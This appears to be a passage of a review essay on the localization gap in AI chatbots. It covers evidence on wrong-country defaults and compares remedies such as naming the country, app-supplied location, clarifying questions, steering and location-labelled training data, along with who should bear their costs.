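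Some Americans do the same kind of hidden work that Oyemike and colleagues found in Nairobi and Lagos. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented American dialects in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. They included African American, Creole, Caribbean Hispanic and Native American speakers. Most said they constantly had to adjust to speech recognition, such as by over-pronouncing words or switching to another way of speaking. Many blamed themselves when it failed, even though they recognized that its designers hadn't had them in mind. The study is about voice technology rather than chatbots, and it has no comparison group of standard American English speakers.

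Schooling may matter more than region, as it did in experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, where a good education removed most of the differences between countries. A lawyer in Nairobi who writes fluent English and knows to mention Kenya may get more from a chatbot than someone in rural Alabama who left school at 16. Living in a Western country does not guarantee good results either, as the British participants in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment showed.

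The non-Western category still reflects some real differences. The languages that need the most tokens for the same text come mostly from Asia and Africa, and INCLUDE-2.0 found the largest shares of apparently missing knowledge in Ghana, Nigeria and Ethiopia. Some users also face several problems at once. Someone who writes in Amharic on a slow connection may wait longer for a reply, get a worse one and find it harder to check, while an Australian mostly has to watch for the occasional answer based on an American rule. Region is a rough proxy for several causes, so evaluators would learn more by separately recording the country a model assumes and the user's language, schooling and connection.

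### How to compare users' effort fairly

None of these studies compares how much work people in different regions do to reach a usable answer. Those that record users' experience cover only non-Western countries or only the United States, or are too small to compare groups. The studies that compare groups use written or simulated prompts and measure the model's replies.

A better study could follow the experiment by Bean and colleagues, who gave people a task and measured what they ended up with. Researchers could recruit participants in, for example, the United States, Australia, Kenya and Indonesia, and match them on schooling, experience with chatbots and quality of internet connection. Everyone would get the same practical task, such as finding out when a tax return is due, with the correct answer set separately for each country. Participants would choose their own words and language.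 A control group in each country would use a search engine, because a rule may be harder to find in one country than another. The researchers would record the number of messages, the time spent, the other sources people consulted and whether the final answer was right. Afterwards, they would ask participants which country they thought the answer applied to, to see who had noticed a wrong assumption.

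Measuring only the extra time and messages would be misleading, because users spend no effort correcting errors they don't notice. Suppose 100 people in each of two countries ask about a local rule, and 10 people in the first country and 50 in the second get a foreign rule instead. If one in five of those people notices and spends two minutes correcting it, the first group does 4 minutes of extra work in total and the second does 20, a difference of less than 10 seconds per person when averaged over everyone who asked. But 8 people in the first group and 40 in the second leave with the wrong rule. If only one of the 50 noticed, the second group would seem to do less work than the first, although 49 of its members would have the wrong rule.

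Such a study would need about 290 people in each group to detect a fall in correct final answers from 80 to 70 per cent by the usual statistical standards. Before adding control groups, four countries would take about 1,160 people, fewer than Bean and colleagues recruited in the UK alone. Separating the effect of schooling from that of region would take more people, because each country's sample would need enough participants with little education, whom online recruitment tends to miss.

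## Ways to close the gap and what each one costs

The right local answer depends on which country the question is about. The user can name the country, the app can supply it, or the model can guess it from the language of the question or ask the user. The developer can also train the model to handle such questions better. These remedies differ in who does the work and what can go wrong.

### The user names the country

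Naming the country takes a few seconds and usually brings out a local fact if the model has learned it. It works less reliably for values, which most studies of cultural prompting have tested. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) was an early large test, and its 2024 journal version covers five OpenAI models up to GPT-4o. Each model answered ten questions from international surveys, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, first as an average human being and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. Answers to these questions place a country on a map with two axes, survival to self-expression values and traditional to secular values. The researchers measured how far each model's answers fell from the real survey results.

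With no country named, GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan's, at 4.10. Cultural prompting, which asks the model to answer as someone from a given country, cut Jordan's distance to 0.36 and the average across all countries from 2.42 to 1.57. With the three newest models, it improved the fit for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and made no improvement or worsened the fit for the rest. With GPT-4o, Finland's distance rose to 2.43 and Switzerland's rose from 0.45 to 2.48. Taiwan's also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though the model had much more room to improve there.

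Results for newer models are also mixed. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with a 24-question survey that scores a country on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They ran the survey on each model 50 times without naming a country and 50 times for each of six named countries. Naming the country brought seven of the eight models closer to the six countries' scores overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from those scores fell from 1,037 to 792 points, about 24 per cent. The exception was Llama 3.1, which moved away from the named country in five of six cases and whose total distance grew by at least 27 per cent.

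When told to answer for France, the models gave answers further from real French ones than when no country was named, and the combined distance rose from 1,310 to 1,489. All eight models' answers were then closer to American answers than to French ones. Luther and Brown take this as a sign that American culture dominates how the models represent the West. The survey is a coarse measure, though, because ten of its questions got nearly the same average answer from every model for every country, so a few questions account for most of the differences.

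*Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis on eight models and eight countries, also found that naming the country often helped, but by very uneven amounts. It adds that answers can get closer to a country without moving in the right direction. Suppose a country lies 3 units east and 1 unit north of a model's starting point on a cultural map. If the prompt moves the model 1 unit east and half a unit south, the distance falls from 3.2 to 2.5, even though the model has moved the wrong way on the north-south dimension.

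Much of this research asks the model to play a person from a country, whereas someone who writes "I live in Turkey" wants help that suits them. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) separates these two requests and warns that answers can move towards a country's survey averages without representing its people faithfully. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), cultural role-play improved commercial models' fit on one questionnaire but did not consistently improve their open-ended answers. The experiment by Arif and colleagues is therefore better evidence of what a user gains. In that experiment, a line naming the country raised the share of advice that fit local custom by 14 to 23 points.

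A user who names their country may also get answers that reflect the values of compatriots with whom they have little in common. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* found that a general cultural persona resembles some subgroups more than others, and that the favoured subgroups vary between communities. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) reports that models represented dominant groups better, and warns against assuming that group membership determines a person's preferences.

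### What naming the country does to the answers

Naming the country can also make answers more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write stories from 24 short prompts, 30 times each, with and without a sentence naming the country. They measured how similar the stories were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Naming the country raised similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.301 to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-4o, similarity rose from 0.317 to 0.324, which could be due to chance. The researchers also used a language model to compare the stories, and it rated those written with the country named as more stereotyped, but no readers from those countries judged them.

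*Metaphors We Compute By* (Chang, Qu and Li, 2026) shows the effect more clearly. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom, and told it to avoid clichés. For each topic, they asked 20 times for each of five countries and 20 times with no country named. Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 used the same image of a clay pot that shatters and releases the air inside it into the sky. Most of those for death in China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots.

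Metaphors were less varied when a country was named in 24 of the 25 combinations of country and concept, all except death in Japan. Some narrowing is expected, since a request for an Indian metaphor rules out most others, and naming the United States narrowed the results too. The clay pot comes from a real tradition, so one reader might find it apt, but it becomes a problem when thousands of people ask and nearly all of them get the same image.

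These side effects matter for stories and advice but hardly at all for emergency numbers, where every user in a country should get the same answer. Users may also be able to give less context. In tests by Veselovsky and colleagues, a single local word greatly reduced the localization gap, though they did not check whether such a word also makes stories more alike.

### The product supplies the context

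An app can add the user's country to every prompt automatically, at almost no cost to the company. It might take the country from the account settings, the IP address or facts saved from earlier chats, and put it in the system prompt or a short profile. The model then receives much the same information as when a user names the country, so the gains on local facts should be similar. They would also reach people who wouldn't think to mention where they live.

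The model may then use the location where it isn't wanted. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 100 requests unrelated to place and told them the user was in one of 193 countries. Asked for a metaphor about time for a user in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B called time "a tide in Kiribati". The table shows how often a reply mentioned the user's country. With no location supplied, the rate was 0.04 per cent or less.

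| Model | Location in the system prompt (%) | Location in a profile (%) | Location in both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7 | 14.1 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5 | 17.2 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 16.0 | 11.1 |

Even a profile that gave the location as "Unknown" raised Llama's rate to between 0.5 and 2.9 per cent, because the model sometimes treated the word as a place and wrote of "the kingdom of Unknown". Col and Chan also tried further training to stop the mentions, but it made almost no difference to Llama and made Qwen worse.

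The rates partly reflect how the researchers wrote their prompts. The system prompt included the instruction to "avoid being generic", which is close to a request for local detail, and no instruction to use the location only when the answer depended on it. A company could add that instruction, though the researchers didn't test how well it would work. Many of the mentions are also harmless. An Australian who asks for the plot of an action film may be glad to find it set in Sydney. But the count includes only replies that name the country or something in it, so it misses subtler changes such as a stereotyped character.

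A product can also supply the wrong country. Someone on holiday in Thailand may ask about taxes at home, and an internet address can be misleading. Guessing from personal details is riskier. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) told models the user's first name and asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions, using 900 names from 30 countries. With Korean or Russian names, the share of Llama's replies that leaned towards the matching culture rose by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. With Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names, some models gave fewer suggestions from the matching culture than when they were given no name.

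Names are a poor guide to culture for immigrants, their descendants and mixed families. A Korean American who asks what to wear to a wedding in Chicago doesn't necessarily want to hear about hanbok. The problem could affect many people. In an OpenAI analysis cited by Pawar and colleagues, the user's name was the most common thing that ChatGPT had stored about people. *Prompt and Prejudice* also found that names influenced models' answers less reliably than an explicit prompt did.

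Using a person's country also raises privacy concerns. A country reveals little by itself, but *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that details from many conversations can together disclose things people don't expect. Col and Chan worry that hidden location data could lead to people in different regions getting different answers without their knowledge or consent. A country setting that users can see, change and switch off would avoid much of this. Each person would spend a few seconds on it once instead of a few seconds with every question, but the setting would still be wrong whenever they asked about somewhere else.

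Some governments want versions of these products made for their countries. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. The company says that localization may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, and that ChatGPT will tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that even the global ChatGPT will follow Emirati content law in the United Arab Emirates. Semafor suggests that in a country with such a law, someone who asks about gay rights might get only a notice that the request is illegal. The same arrangement could give users there better local facts and cut off their access to other information.

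### The model goes by the language

When neither the user nor the app specifies a country, the model can still treat the language of the question as a clue to it. Two of the main studies of wrong-country answers seem to disagree about whether it should.

LocQA counts an American answer to a question in Korean as bias unless South Korea has the same answer. A model that always answered Korean questions for South Korea would do well on it. Wang and Suresh consider that habit a risk in itself. People write in the language they find most comfortable, and immigrants, international students and the children of migrants often need the rules of another country. A Korean speaker in Los Angeles who asks for the emergency number needs 911, which LocQA would score as American bias.

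Mor-Lan and colleagues disagree with Wang and Suresh less than it seems. Wang and Suresh object to relying on the language alone, and Mor-Lan and colleagues also say that a language seldom identifies one country. They note that French is official in 29 countries, and they want developers to treat location as separate from language. The remaining dispute is over what a model should do when the language is all it has. LocQA scores the model's guess, while Wang and Suresh would rather the model didn't guess without saying so.

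How well a model can guess a user's country from their language depends on where the speakers live. If 95 of every 100 people who ask in a language live in one country, a model that answers for that country is right for 95 of them, far more than if it answered for the United States. But the other five always get answers for the wrong country, and they are often newcomers, who are least likely to notice because they know little about the local system. The guess fails far more often in Spanish, because no single country has most of the speakers.

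Language is also a better clue to someone's culture than to the laws that apply to them. The Korean speaker in Los Angeles may well want Korean customs when planning a child's first birthday party but American rules when filling in a tax form. LocQA has questions of both kinds, whereas Wang and Suresh tested only public rules and services, where a wrong guess does the most harm. Even for cultural questions, the language used may have little effect on the answer. Tao and colleagues cite evidence from 14 countries that asking in the local language does not reliably produce answers that match local values.

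### The model asks

When the available clues don't show which country a user is in, a model can ask, but current models seldom ask clarifying questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked important information. Models asked for it in fewer than 11 per cent of those cases.

Their benchmark, VagueBench, removes parts of complete requests. One vague version of "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" omits the goal ("Work on this article, five bullet points..."), and the other omits nearly everything ("Help me work on this article"). Another language model plays the user and reveals a missing detail only if the tested model asks about it. The table shows how often models asked a question before answering, which they should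 do for the two vague versions but not for the complete one.

| Model | Goal removed (%) | Goal and details removed (%) | Complete request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

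Telling Qwen to ask clarifying questions when necessary made it ask them far more often, so it evidently could ask but didn't by default. But it asked almost as often when the request was already complete, which means the instruction didn't make it better at spotting missing information.

Training fixed most of this. For each vague request, Zhang and colleagues had a stronger model propose several questions at every point in a conversation, recorded what the simulated user would reveal in response, and continued from there. They scored each question on how much it uncovered immediately and how complete the final answers were in the conversations that followed. They then trained Qwen to prefer questions that scored above the average for that point. Its final answers also improved, and on the vaguest requests, a combined measure of how much of the user's need an answer covered and how little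 invented content it contained rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

The trained model's success may not carry over fully to questions about countries. VagueBench's test requests came from the same process as the training data. Questions like "What is the emergency number?" are closer to those in AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that can have more than one correct answer. On AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, the trained Qwen asked a clarifying question 16.3 per cent of the time, up from 1.1, and a Gemma model trained in the same way did so 34.4 per cent of the time. VagueBench is also entirely in English, and its simulated users always cooperate. Real users may ignore the clarifying question, change the subject or give up.

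Asking users for their country takes up everyone's time, even when the model would have guessed correctly. Suppose the question takes 15 seconds to answer, and the model's best guess is wrong for 5 users in 100. If a wrong answer wastes two minutes, guessing loses an average of 6 seconds per user, so the model should guess. If a wrong tax deadline wastes two hours, the average loss is 6 minutes, so the model should ask. Wang and Suresh accept that frequent questions are tiresome, particularly for newcomers who don't yet know the official terms, and recommend asking about location when an answer depends strongly on national rules. Zhang and colleagues add that a model trained to ask could collect more personal information than it needs, so users should be able to decline.

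### The model states its assumption or lists several answers

A model can also answer at once and say which country it has assumed. "In Spain, the number is 112" is only two words longer than "The number is 112", and it gives a reader in Mexico a way to notice the mistake, though they still have to send a second message to get the right number. Wang and Suresh want the assumed country stated at the beginning of the reply. User studies are still needed to measure how many people read this label and act on it.

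If a model lists answers for several countries, users whose country is on the list don't need to send a second message. Instruction-tuned models increasingly do this, but Mor-Lan and colleagues found that this practice is closely associated with adding American answers. They object that the models choose the extra countries unevenly and keep returning to the United States as the point of comparison.

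The length of the list is a bigger obstacle. LocQA includes 20 Spanish-speaking countries, and a reply that covered all of them would be tedious to read. A reply that covers three will probably leave out Bolivia or Honduras, which models already tend to neglect. If the system asks which country the user is in, a Bolivian can answer as quickly as a Mexican. Wang and Suresh would use a short comparison of countries only when the system has to respond before it knows the user's location.

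### The developer changes the model

Steering, which adds a direction for a country to the model's internal state, closed between about a sixth and two-thirds of the localization gap in Gemma 2 9B, depending on the topic. It had milder side effects than naming the country, which raised the average similarity between Gemma's stories across five languages from 0.331 to 0.372. Steering raised it only to 0.338. The model that judged the stories also rated the steered ones as less stereotyped and truer to the culture than those written with the country named.

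Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that steering is gentler because it changes only one late layer, and only while the model writes its reply, whereas a sentence in the prompt affects the whole computation. It may also be gentler partly because it does less. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so developers and people who run open models can use it, but someone using an app can't. Whoever applies it must also know which country to steer towards, unless they use the weaker general vector that follows the language of the prompt.

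Developers can also teach a model during its initial training which facts belong to which place. Training text usually has no label showing where it comes from. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models from scratch on news articles. For some models, each article began with its web address, country and continent, and for others it did not. They then asked both kinds of model questions whose answers differ between two countries, such as which agency publishes the census, and told them which country applied.

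The researchers counted how often a model favoured the right answer for each country when they changed the label. Training with labels raised this from 6.0 to 7.8 per cent for models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4 to 24.1 per cent for models with 3 billion. The larger size helped much more than the labels did, and even the best model failed on about three-quarters of the pairs. On a simpler measure, choosing the right answer for one country, models with labels in both training and the prompt beat models with neither by 6.7 percentage points at the smaller size and 9.2 at the larger. That gain includes the effect of naming the country in the prompt.

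Labels take little work to add because developers often already have the web addresses, and the labelled models needed less text to predict news equally well. But developers have to include the labels from the start of training, and the user or the app must still specify the relevant country with each question. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only English and fairly small models, so the benefit for a leading commercial model could be larger or smaller.

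Neither steering nor labels can supply a fact that was missing from the training text. The experiment in Persian by Oji and colleagues showed that a developer needs local text for that. Training on local material can also bring a model's values closer to a country's, but Tao and colleagues note that few organizations can afford it. Luther and Brown describe efforts in Sweden and Japan as having had limited results, and point out that a company with users in many countries might need many such models. For widely used models, developers can avoid building separate versions by adding local text to the general training data, but they must find and check that text for each place.

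### Who ought to bear the cost

One way to divide the work is to give each job to whoever can do it with the least effort. Legal scholars apply a similar principle to accidents, asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. A user who adds their country to ten questions a week spends about 26 minutes a year doing so. For a million users, that comes to about 430,000 hours a year, or the work of more than 200 full-time employees. A country setting in the app would save most of that time, and a company has to build it only once.

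The same principle leaves it to users to name the relevant country, because only they know when a question is about a cousin in Toronto or a job offer in Dubai. Typing a country's name takes little effort, and it lets people decide what to reveal and when their background matters. An app that infers the country from a user's name or old conversations makes that decision for them.

Tao and colleagues say that users, especially those outside English-speaking and Protestant European countries, will need to evaluate answers critically for cultural bias, and they ask developers to monitor their models. This is a reasonable description of what careful users have to do at present, but it is hard to defend as a permanent division of labour because the people who get the most wrong answers would also have the most checking to do.

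Wang and Suresh connect this to research on administrative burden, the time and effort people spend dealing with official systems. An answer based on another country's rules can send someone to the wrong agency or omit a benefit they could have claimed. The people who know least about local institutions are the most exposed. They are often migrants, for whom guessing the country from the language of the question is also most likely to fail. Cohere describes users who have to explain in detail how their circumstances differ from a model's defaults, and Oyemike and colleagues call such work a debt in their survey. A Kenyan who pays the same subscription as an American gets less for it whenever the model defaults to America.

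Developers can reply that every remedy burdens someone else. Clarifying questions slow down people whose country was already obvious, and longer answers are harder to read. Collecting and checking text in Oromo may cost far more than its speakers will ever pay in subscriptions, so other customers or a government would have to cover the difference. A government that pays may want to influence what the model tells its citizens.

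This objection is strongest for missing knowledge, which is expensive to supply, but it is weak for stating the assumed country, which takes a few words and no private information. A developer that sells a product worldwide can hardly argue that adding those words is too expensive. Without them, the user has to find an error that the reply gives no sign of.
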